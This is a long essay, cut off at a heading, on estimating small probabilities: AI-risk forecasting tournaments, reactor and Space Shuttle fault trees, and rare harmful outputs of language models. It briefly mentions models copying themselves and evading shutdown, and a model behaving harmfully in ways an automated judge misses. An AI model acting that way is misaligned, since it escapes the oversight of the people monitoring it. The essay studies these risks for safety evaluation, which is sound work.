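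Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) scores 18 months of more recent AI forecasts. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they reached $100 billion by July. Todd was more bullish than most, but he predicted that models would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

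This is a good reason to prefer AI experts to superforecasters on how fast AI will improve. It is weaker evidence of general skill, because both sets of forecasts come from one long run of rapid improvement, in which anyone who expected more progress did better, whatever their reasons.

It is weaker still as evidence about extinction, since people can agree about the pace of AI and disagree about its dangers. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, assuming that AI able to replace human labour, or equally transformative AI, arrived by 2070. On that assumption, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The assumption removed much of the disagreement about timing, but the experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', compared with about nine times without it.

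### What a correlation near zero can show

The institute also compared each participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The more accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others.

With 169 participants, chance alone can easily produce a correlation of up to about 0.15 in either direction. Luck in the accuracy scores would also make any real relationship look weaker. If a quarter of the variation in the scores reflected lasting skill and the rest reflected luck, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and worry would appear as only 0.15. Participants did not have to answer every short-range question, so some scores depend on fewer than 38 answers. The result is evidence against a strong relationship, but a moderate one remains possible.

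A correlation also can't show whether the accurate forecasters' risk estimates were accurate. If the best forecasters all gave figures near the truth and the worst scattered evenly above and below it, the correlation would be zero even though skill had carried over perfectly. A narrower spread among the best forecasters would be better evidence that skill carried over, though they might agree only because they share a mistake.

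Karger had expected the results to be "muddled". Participants who disagreed about long-term risk had made similar short-range forecasts, so scoring those forecasts could show little difference between them. Such a result was likely whether or not forecasting skill carries over, so it is weak evidence either way.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a follow-up study by the Forecasting Research Institute, looked for short-range questions that would separate people better. It brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. According to Karger, the worried group put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 25% and the sceptical group at 0.1%. Participants estimated how much they would change their minds if various events happened by 2030. By their estimates, learning the answer to the best question would close the gap by only about one percentage point on average.

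One of the questions was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Such a finding would raise the sceptics' estimate from 0.1% to 1%. But they gave it only about a 1% chance, so to be consistent they should lower their estimate only slightly, to 0.091%, if years pass without one.

Much of the dispute was about timing. The worried group gave a 40% chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, within the next 1,000 years, and the sceptics gave 30%. A good record on questions about the next two or three years is unlikely to show who is right about the century in which the danger is greatest.

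### Numbers that depend on the wording

People with sound views about a catastrophe may still be unable to express them as a small probability. When the institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100, the median answer was 5%, and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, it gave people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for any extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, as titotal recounts in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*.

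The second figure for AI is 600,000 times lower than the first. titotal attributes the change to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever numbers come to mind. Anchoring can push estimates up or down, since people think of numbers above 1 when asked for percentages and of lotteries when asked for odds. When the institute removed the least likely events from its list of examples, several people chose the lowest number that remained, and may have meant only that the risk was very small.

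As of 2024, the institute had not repeated the experiment with superforecasters or experts. Both groups are more used to probabilities and would presumably be harder to sway. But even an effect one-sixth as strong on a logarithmic scale would change an estimate about ninefold, which is more than the gap between superforecasters' and AI experts' estimates.

Researchers can test how well people handle small probabilities by asking about events with known frequencies. In the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. Her first guess was below 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed it to 1 in 70,000, close to Karger's answer of about 1 in 50,000. Practicing on such questions could remove errors that come from unfamiliarity with small numbers, but it can't provide knowledge about events that have never happened.

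### Weighting experts by test questions

The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a method that tests experts on questions as similar as possible to the questions of interest. Experts answer both sets of questions. The test questions come from their own field, and the analyst knows the answers or will soon learn them. The analyst then combines the experts' answers to the questions of interest, giving more weight to those who did well on the test.

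In the usual version, experts estimate quantities. For each one, they give a value that they think has a 5% chance of being too high, a middle value, and a value that has a 5% chance of being too low. These values divide the possible answers into four ranges with probabilities pᵢ of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If a share sᵢ of the n true answers falls into range i, the analyst calculates

D = 2n Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

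The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by chance. With 20 questions, about one true answer should fall in each outer range and nine in each inner one, which gives a score of 1. The score falls to 0.62 with two in each outer range and eight in each inner one, and to 0.006 with four and six. An expert's weight is this score multiplied by a measure of how narrow their ranges are, so that nobody does well by giving uselessly wide ranges. Experts with very low calibration scores may get no weight.

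Studies of whether the weights help have found mixed results. Robert Clemen reported in 2008 that Cooke's method beat a simple average of the experts in 9 of 14 studies when tested on questions that were not used to set the weights. A method with no advantage would do at least that well about one time in five. In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke analysed 33 newer studies, using 80% of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to check them. The method did better than the simple average in 26 of the 33 on a measure that combined calibration with informativeness. But its calibration on the held-back questions was worse than the simple average's, so its advantage came from giving narrower ranges.

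These checks measure how well skill carries over between test questions, but they cannot measure whether it carries over to the question of interest, which usually has no known answer. It is plausible that skill carries over to that question for a volcano, where the test can cover past eruptions and the behaviour of the same mountain. For extinction caused by AI, the nearest available questions are probably about AI's progress, and the institute learned little about long-term risk from good answers to those.

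Cooke's method is also much harder to use when experts give probabilities of events instead of ranges for quantities. Hanea and Nane (2019), in *Calibrating experts' probabilistic assessments for improved probabilistic predictions*, describe a version that sorts forecasts into ten bins, from 5% to 95%. They cite a rule of thumb that each bin should contain enough forecasts to expect at least four events and four non-events. This requires 80 forecasts in the 5% bin and 288 in all, but they expect most studies to have only tens of questions. A bin for probabilities of 1 in 10,000 would need 40,000 forecasts.

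Hanea and Nane propose a score that works with fewer questions. But it essentially tests only overall calibration, the match between the total number of events and the number expected, so an expert who overestimates common events and underestimates rare ones could get a perfect score.

### Rewarding people for predicting each other

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit existential risk badly because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find. They propose reciprocal scoring, which does not require waiting for an outcome. Two panels of skilled forecasters work separately on the same question, and each forecaster scores better the closer their forecast is to the other panel's median. If forecasters do not know how the other panel might err, the best way to predict its answer should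 be to work out the true one.

In an experiment that Karger described to Rodriguez and Harris, researchers divided 1,500 members of the public into three groups and asked them questions that would soon resolve. One group had no incentive to be accurate, another had a proper scoring rule, and the third had to predict what superforecasters would say. The two groups with incentives were about equally accurate, and both beat the group without one. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, adds that these two groups also matched in time spent and number of sources consulted. The review notes that the experiment did not use the full reciprocal scoring method, in which panels predict each other, because its participants predicted an outside group of proven forecasters.

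The experiment shows that the incentive makes people put in effort, but not that a panel's median is close to the truth when there is little evidence. Suppose the evidence, properly weighed, supports a probability of 4%, but a shared habit of thought leads both panels to 0.4%. Anyone who reports 0.4% then gets the best score, and a forecaster who reasons correctly and reports 4% gets a bad one.

Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that forecasters in a second tournament could start from the first one's now-public medians, 0.38% and 3%, confident that others will do the same. The estimates might then move closer together without any new evidence.

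In the tournament, people who predicted others' forecasts well tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among the best fifth of superforecasters by this measure, the median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%, and among the best fifth of experts it was 0.24%. Hadshar and the institute suggest that readers might give these figures more weight if skill at predicting others goes with accuracy in the long run. But the expert figure comes from only five people. The superforecasters' advantage over the experts also came entirely from predicting other superforecasters. They are a small community and often discuss forecasts with one another, so the advantage may reflect knowledge of their colleagues' opinions more than knowledge of the risk.

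### Whether such estimates should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on probabilities of extinction from AI. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past frequencies, a reliable model or a good track record. In their view, AI has no suitable reference class and no model comparable to the physics of asteroids, and a good record on other questions is not evidence of skill at this one. They add that a government which restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that a number based on a forecaster's intuition is not an explanation. They are more favourable to forecasts of AI milestones, where a good record is evidence of future success.

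The tournament supports part of this argument. Its results gave no evidence that short-range accuracy identifies the people with the best risk estimates, though they did not rule it out. The results also weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's passing claim that, if either group's figures deserve any weight, the superforecasters' deserve more than the AI experts'. They base this on earlier research in which trained forecasters beat specialists, but in the tournament the two groups were equally accurate overall and the experts did better on AI.

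Defenders of such forecasts answer that policymakers will rely on beliefs about the risk anyway, and that expressing those beliefs only in words obscures them. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves mention Lina Khan, who as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission called herself an optimist about AI because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. They take this as a sign that people misread such numbers, but few listeners would have guessed from the word "optimist" alone that she put the risk that high.

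Stating estimates as numbers also exposes inconsistencies. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1 in a million. They also give a 1% chance to a huge AI-assisted cyberattack and say such an attack would raise their extinction estimate to 1 in 1,000. Those last two figures imply a chance of at least 1 in 100,000, ten times their original estimate. Finding this error requires no forecasting track record, but correcting it only makes the estimates consistent, not necessarily accurate.

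Defenders also value how forecasts change as news arrives. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd's probability that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, about two weeks before the invasion. This was a useful warning about an event with no obvious reference class. But forecasters could learn from a long history of wars and troop movements, and they found out within weeks whether they were right.

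A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that the unreliability of forecasts also weakens their own position. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restrictions on AI development and say that these would probably increase the risk, which is also a claim about an uncertain future. They recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why policies should not also have to help if the risk is high. They answered that anyone who wants to limit freedom bears the burden of proof.

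That is a principle about government, and regulators of hazardous plants often apply the opposite one. When no one can justify a figure for a plant's risk, an operator who must show that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 gets no permit. If the government must instead show that the risk is above that level, the plant opens. Knowing that the estimates are unreliable therefore isn't enough to reach a decision without a rule about who has to prove what.

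Karger suggests testing a decision against both groups' estimates. If a precaution is worthwhile whenever the risk of extinction exceeds 0.1%, it is justified by both the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%, so nobody has to decide which group to trust. If it is worthwhile only above 1%, the answer depends on which group is trusted. Some decisions do seem to come out the same with either group. When the institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, superforecasters and experts both gave the largest share to AI.

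## Building a small probability from parts that can be checked

Experts were estimating the risk of unprecedented disasters long before forecasting tournaments existed. In 1957, the US Atomic Energy Commission polled experts on how likely a reactor was to lose its cooling water while its emergency cooling and containment both failed. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the agency put the probability at around 1 in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact ...".

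Engineers have since found a way to rely less on such polls. They describe a rare accident as a chain of more common failures and measure how often each one happens.

### Chains of ordinary failures

An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a burst pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether that system works. A fault tree runs in the other direction. It starts with the failure of a system and traces the combinations of smaller faults that could cause it. If any one of several rare faults is enough, their probabilities roughly add up. If all of them must occur, the probabilities multiply, as long as each one takes the earlier faults into account:

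P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

Suppose a plant's main cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, and each of its two emergency pumps fails to start once in 100 attempts. The core melts only if the pipe breaks and both pumps fail. If the failures are independent, the yearly probability of a meltdown is 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10 million. By the rule of three, supporting that figure directly would take 30 million plant-years without a meltdown. Supporting the separate figures takes only about 3,000 plant-years without a pipe break and 300 successful starts of each pump.

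Now suppose both pumps draw their power from one switchboard, which fails once in 1,000 attempts. Suppose also that once in 100,000 years an earthquake hits the plant hard enough to break the pipe and both pumps.

| What the tree includes | Yearly probability of a melt |
|---|---|
| Independent failures only | 1 in 10 million |
| Also the shared switchboard | 1.1 in 1 million |
| Also the earthquake | 1.1 in 100,000 |

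Multiplying the separate failure rates gives the wrong answer because one event can cause several failures. The switchboard is ten times as reliable as either pump, but the chance that it fails makes a melt 11 times as likely. Including the earthquake raises the probability of a melt to about 110 times the original figure.

Testing each pump separately would hardly reveal the switchboard problem, because it raises a pump's failure rate only from 1% to 1.1%, and telling those rates apart reliably takes over 100,000 starts. Starting both pumps together is much more informative, since about 2,700 joint starts have a 95% chance of producing at least one double failure. But nobody can test the pumps in a large earthquake on demand, so the analyst has to think of that possibility and estimate its effects.

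### Reactors since 1975

The first large analysis of this kind for nuclear power was the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inherited from the Atomic Energy Commission. American plants of the types it covered had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt. That record alone ruled out only melt rates above about 1.5% per reactor per year. The study's trees produced a figure of about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, 300 times lower than that limit. The team knew that shared causes were a problem, and the study has a separate appendix on ways to bound them.

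According to the NRC's own history, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), the team had improved fault trees far beyond earlier efforts, but limited data left its results uncertain. The executive summary presented the low probabilities with a confidence that hid this uncertainty. In 1977 the NRC appointed a review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis, which praised the method but found that the study had greatly understated its margins of error. *WASH-1400* (1981), an article named after the study's report number, compares the prediction with operating experience and cites an industry report's conclusion that the margins were perhaps too narrow but not necessarily "greatly understated".

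Since 1975, five large power reactors have melted much of their fuel: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years in that time, so the study's rate implies about one melt. If melts were independent, the probability of five or more would be 0.4%. But a single tsunami disabled the cooling of all three Fukushima reactors. If those three melts count as one accident, there have been three accidents, and the probability of three or more is about 8%.

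Chernobyl's reactor was also of a type that the study did not cover. American reactors, which it did cover, have run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years since 1975 with one core melt. Under the study's estimate, the expected number was 0.25 and the chance of at least one was about 22%, so one melt is unremarkable.

The estimate was therefore probably somewhat low, at least for the world as a whole, but not absurd. The study gave its accident probabilities an uncertainty of about a factor of five in either direction, and the top of that range, 1 in 4,000, implies five melts. That is a respectable result for predicting an accident that had never happened at such a plant. Multiplying probabilities can miss accidents like the Fukushima melts, because several reactors on one coast are not independent trials.

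### Two losses in 135 flights

NASA's managers were much less successful at estimating the risk of losing a Space Shuttle. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the breakup of the shuttle Challenger in January 1986. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reports that working engineers put the risk at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, he noted, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

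The flight record of solid-fuel rockets contradicted the shuttle managers' estimate. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights, 121 had failed, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that special care might achieve better than 1 in 100, but probably not 1 in 1,000. Each shuttle used two such rockets, so even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 per rocket would put the risk from the rockets alone at about 1 in 500. NASA officials replied that the record came from unmanned rockets and that the probability of success for a manned flight was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

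The main engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of operation, but only three failures came in the second half of that time. Feynman guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. An engine runs for about 500 seconds on a mission, so this implies a probability of about 1 in 500 per engine per mission. NASA's engineers estimated 1 in 300, the manufacturer's engineers 1 in 10,000 and NASA's managers 1 in 100,000.

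By the end of the program in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The probability of exactly two losses is 24% if the risk per flight is 1 in 100, but less than 1 in a million if it is 1 in 100,000. The record therefore favours the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 by a factor of about 260,000.

Even the engineers may have been optimistic about the early flights. A later NASA analysis put the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, according to a report on collectSPACE. At those rates, the shuttle had a 7% chance of surviving the 24 flights before Challenger's last. However, a first loss on the 25th flight is about equally probable under NASA's later figures (0.7%) and under a constant risk of 1 in 100 (0.8%). We can't tell from the outcomes alone which is right, so the higher figures depend on what engineers later learned about the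 shuttle's parts.

Hamlin (2011) used such knowledge in *Shuttle Risk Progression* to estimate the risk at important points in the program. The risk did not fall much during the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. It fell sharply only after the losses of Challenger and Columbia made those causes obvious, and by the end it was almost ten times lower than at the start. A fault tree drawn in 1981 would have omitted or underrated some of the most important branches.

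### Near misses

A near miss is an incident in which part of the chain happens but the accident does not. Near misses are more common than accidents, so a tree can be tested against them much sooner. In 10,000 years of operation, the plant with the shared switchboard should have about ten broken pipes, but only about 0.2 cases in which a pipe breaks and at least one pump also fails. If three such cases are on record, the tree is almost certainly wrong, because three or more would occur only about 0.1% of the time if the tree were right.

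Analysts can also weight each near miss by the probability that it would have led to an accident. A broken pipe with both pumps available has a weight of 1.1 in 1,000, and one with a pump out for repair has a weight of 1.1 in 100. Ten broken pipes in 10,000 years, all with both pumps available, then add up to 0.011 of a melt, or 1.1 in a million per year. After the Lewis review, the NRC started a program to assess reactor incidents in roughly this way. The weights come from the same tree, though, so they will be too low if the tree omits a shared cause.

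The Challenger disaster shows how people can mistake a near miss for evidence of safety. On several earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets, but the seals had held. In one case, the erosion reached a third of the seal's radius. Because a seal in an experiment had failed only when cut to a depth of one radius, officials called this "a safety factor of three".

Feynman objected that the designers had not expected any erosion. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under a normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. NASA's formula for predicting erosion came from fitting a curve to scattered data, and some measurements were twice as high as the curve. Erosion twice as deep as predicted was therefore quite possible and would use up most of the supposed margin.

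A seal that erodes but holds is some evidence of strength, but the erosion is also evidence that the fault tree is missing a mechanism. How much a near miss should raise the estimate depends on whether engineers understand what stopped it. If one pump failed and a second started as designed, the tree already covers the incident. Nobody at NASA could explain why some flights had more erosion than others, so there was no way to tell how close the next one would come to failure.

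### The chance that the argument is wrong

A tree can also contain an arithmetical error or rest on bad physics. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that any calculated risk is really the probability of the event on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the claim that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

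A safety report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose this is 1 in a billion, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the probability of catastrophe if it is flawed is 1 in 1,000. The overall probability is then just over 1 in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. The table keeps the last two probabilities at 1 in 1,000 and varies the report's estimate.

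| Report's estimate | Overall probability | Share due to a possible flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.01 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | 50% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 99.9% |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in a million | 99.9999% |

Lowering the estimate below about 1 in a million makes almost no difference. The worst-case method for safety claims described earlier is close to a special case, in which a flawed claim makes failure certain.

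The same calculation would have helped at NASA. Someone might have given the managers' argument a 90% chance of being sound and put the risk at 1 in 50 if the argument was unsound. Their overall estimate would then have been 1 in 500 per flight, 200 times the managers' figure.

One objection is that a flaw could also mean the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues agree that this is possible in general, but a risk estimated at 1 in a billion can be only slightly lower and could be far higher. Another objection is that applying the formula seems to rule out every action, since nobody can be certain that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. They reply that without a plausible mechanism, holding on to the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world as dropping it, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own paper, and find that even someone who thinks it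 is 90% likely to be wrong should raise the estimate from 1 in a billion to about 1 in 10 million.

Some tiny probabilities pass this test. Ord and colleagues note that running a lottery requires getting probabilities below 1 in a million right. But a lottery has a simple mechanism and millions of tickets, so errors in the odds soon show up.

### Estimating the chance of a flaw

Ord and colleagues suggest starting with how often scientists make serious mistakes. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 6 in 100,000 articles, but one statistical model put the rate at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treat such rates as a lower bound, because many serious flaws never lead to a retraction. The rate could differ in physics or engineering, however, and few biomedical papers receive as much checking as a major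 safety report. For ordinary engineering, the record of past safety claims would be a closer guide, and Bishop and colleagues urge regulators to study it.

They also divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations:

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculations correct)

In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory left out the heat from radioactive decay inside the Earth, which nobody yet knew about. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory but left a reaction involving lithium-7 out of their model. The explosion was equivalent to 15 million tonnes of TNT instead of the predicted 4 to 8 million. As evidence of how often calculations go wrong, Ord and colleagues cite hospitals, where staff make dosing errors in about 1% to 2% of cases, although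 lives depend on getting the numbers right. They consider an error rate of 1 in 1,000 reasonable for a simple calculation in a risk analysis.

Small error rates add up in a long argument. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, physicists considered whether it might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth. One analysis put the probability below 2 in a billion per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument had a 0.3% chance of being flawed. That chance of a flaw would add more to the estimated risk than the published figure, unless the probability of disaster given a flawed argument was below about 1 in 1.5 million.

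The safety case relied partly on the fact that the Earth and other bodies had survived natural collisions of the same kind, but it didn't allow for survivorship bias. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out this flaw in 2005, after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was below 1 in a trillion per year. The episode supports Ord and colleagues' claim that experts miss important errors, but it also shows that a flawed argument can have a true conclusion.

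The probability of a catastrophe if the argument fails, P(X | not A), is crucial and the hardest part to estimate. A reasonable starting point is the probability that the other evidence supports without the argument. For a rocket, that might be the failure rate of similar rockets, but no such record exists for a collider that could destroy the Earth.

Ord and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the Large Hadron Collider. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running it, the probability of killing all 6.5 billion people then alive had to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Assuming a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety argument was flawed, the probability of disaster if it was flawed had to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume this without a substantive argument, whereas a physicist might consider even 0.15% far too high an estimate. The collider has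 since run for years without a disaster, but that was likely on either view.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, a co-author of a 2008 analysis of black holes at that collider, spoke of much lower probabilities, below 10⁻⁴⁰. If the argument had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the overall probability could be that low only if P(X | not A) was below 10⁻³⁷.

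The 2008 analysis gave no probability, but it is stronger for having several layers. It argued that any black holes would evaporate, that stable ones would probably keep an electric charge, and that stable, neutral ones would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. If three independent arguments each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 1 in a million. But if they share an assumption that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being false, that assumption accounts for nearly all of the remaining doubt.

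### Rare outputs of language models

Developers of language models also need to estimate the probability of events too rare to see in tests. Language models are easier to study than reactors because a researcher can run one millions of times and inspect its internal calculations. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) defines the problem precisely as estimating how often a given model produces a particular output when an exact rule generates its random inputs.

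Wu and Hilton used three small models and eight kinds of input, such as random English words or strings of hexadecimal digits. Each model output a single token (a word or piece of a word) and always chose the one with the highest score, so only the input was random. For each kind of input, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion samples to find the true probabilities of the output tokens, then chose 256 tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. They limited their estimation methods to 65,536 runs of the model, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

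The more successful approach was importance sampling. It draws inputs from a different distribution, q, that produces the rare output more often, and then corrects for having done so. If p(x) is the probability of input x under the original rule and q(x) its probability under the new one, then

P(rare output) = average over inputs drawn from q of [p(x)/q(x) × 1 if the output occurs, 0 if not]

Suppose the inputs that trigger the output make up 1 in a million of the original inputs but half of those drawn from q. In 1,000 draws from q, about 500 will trigger the output. If each of these has a weight of 0.000001/0.5, or 2 in a million, the estimate is 500 × 0.000002 / 1,000, which is the correct 1 in a million. If q rarely produces some of the triggering inputs, a sample will usually miss them and the estimate will usually be too low.

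Finding triggering inputs can also be impossible in practice. With a cryptographic hash function, for example, nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to calculate by treating the function as random. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried activation extrapolation, which uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output. The method fits a distribution to the activations from ordinary inputs and calculates how much of that distribution would produce the rare token.

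The better version splits the activations for each input into two uncorrelated components and recombines components from different inputs. With n inputs, this gives n² artificial cases, so 65,536 inputs could supply about 4.3 billion. The method assumes that the components are independent, as the simplest fault tree assumes that its pumps fail independently, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other, especially at extreme values. It did better than guessing the same probability for every token, but worse than importance sampling.

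### Choosing how to score the estimates

That ranking depends on how a researcher scores errors. The Brier score would hardly distinguish 1 in 100,000 from 1 in a billion, so Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, a proper scoring rule that depends only on the ratio of the true probability p to the estimate e:

Loss = p/e − ln(p/e) − 1

The Itakura–Saito loss, which Wu and Hilton used to score probability estimates, penalizes underestimates much more than overestimates. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, which importance sampling gives whenever it finds no triggering input. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice.

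Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, published in July, proposed a more flexible alternative, the Shifted-Power Bregman loss:

Loss = ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = p to t = e

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent α sets how much worse it is to underestimate than to overestimate. With ε at zero, α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss, while α = 1.5 makes the two errors equally bad. The table shows the loss in both cases, rescaled to depend only on the ratio.

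| Estimate | Loss with α = 2 | Loss with α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times too high | 3.6 | 16.2 |
| 10 times too high | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| 10 times too low | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| 100 times too low | 94.4 | 16.2 |

With α = 2 and Parulekar and Liu's value of ε, an estimate of zero for a 1-in-a-billion event incurs a penalty of about 3,000.

They also tested multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of less rare steps. Their version scores each set of activations by the gap between the target token and the highest-ranked other token. The method starts with many sets of activations, discards those with the lowest scores, copies the rest and varies the copies slightly without letting them fall below the current threshold. It then raises the threshold and repeats until the target token ranks first. The probability is the product of the shares kept at each step, so 30 steps that each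 keep half would give about 1 in a billion. Unlike the simple fault tree, this method measures each share among the cases that passed the previous step.

With α = 1.5, multilevel splitting beat all the earlier methods on two of the three models and roughly tied with activation extrapolation on the third. With α = 2, activation extrapolation did better because it tended to overestimate. Someone screening for catastrophes may prefer overestimates, but they would be a poor basis for comparing a risk with a fixed limit.

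Multilevel splitting relies on a distribution fitted to the activations, and some of the extreme activations it explores may not correspond to any real input. The true probabilities of the rarest events were also uncertain, because an event with a probability of 1 in a billion should occur only about four times in 4.3 billion samples, which gives a relative standard error of nearly 50%. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not safety certification.

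### Rare answers to one question

Commercial chatbots usually choose each token partly at random, so a question that usually gets safe answers can occasionally get a harmful one. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, asked two models thousands of questions five times each. Of the questions that got five safe answers, 16% got at least one unsafe answer in a further 150 attempts with one model, and 3.8% did with the other. Five safe answers can miss these failures because they rule out only failure rates above about 45%.

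Angell, Singhal and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate such rates with fewer attempts in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (April 2026). They drew answers from an altered version of the model that gave harmful answers more often, then reweighted the answers as Wu and Hilton had reweighted inputs. For example, if 100 of 500 answers are harmful and each is 2,000 times less likely under the original model, the estimate is 100/500 × 1/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, ordinary sampling would need about 30,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer.

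In tests on five models, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary answers while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The agreement is less informative for the rarest cases, because 10,000 answers would include only about one harmful answer at a rate of 1 in 10,000, and the main comparison excluded questions for which ordinary sampling found none.

Another language model judged which answers were harmful, and its mistakes matter more as the true rate falls. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000 and the judge wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless answers, the estimate will be about 11 times the true rate, and drawing more samples won't correct it. In Broadwater and Broadwater's study, the automated judge agreed with a human on only 80% of 200 answers. Angell and colleagues also warn that a capable enough model might behave harmfully in ways a judge fails to notice.

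*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general version that combines samples from several altered distributions. The paper demonstrates the method by estimating how often a small model that writes children's stories produces text that is very hard to read.

Each of these estimates applies only to the inputs the researchers specified. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 harmful questions in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models being tested. Rewording one question raised a model's estimated rate of harmful answers from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000, a factor of 300 million. An estimate for one wording is therefore almost useless for the question in general.

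Estimates for many questions can help to predict the risk from new ones. If F(τ) is the share of questions with a harmful-answer rate of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new questions exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

For instance, if 1 in 1,000 questions exceeds some rate, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 new questions will. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their reworded questions to accurately predict the highest rates among the other 70%. But they had split a single collection at random, so both groups came from the same distribution. The formula's predictions may be inaccurate if users start asking different kinds of questions.

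Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution broad enough to give some probability to every input that a model might receive in use. The estimate would then cover every dangerous input, though perhaps with a probability far too small for current methods to detect. It would still not give the rate of harm in actual use, which depends on how often people enter those inputs. Someone who wants the harmful output and has found an input that comes up once in a billion random draws may enter it every time.

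## How language models' probabilities behave on unfamiliar and rare cases

Measuring how often a model produces a harmful answer requires running it many times. People also ask language models for probabilities about the outside world, such as the chance that a plant will fail. Such a forecast needs the same scrutiny as an expert's, but there is far more evidence for judging it because a model can answer thousands of test questions in an afternoon.

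### Getting a probability from a model

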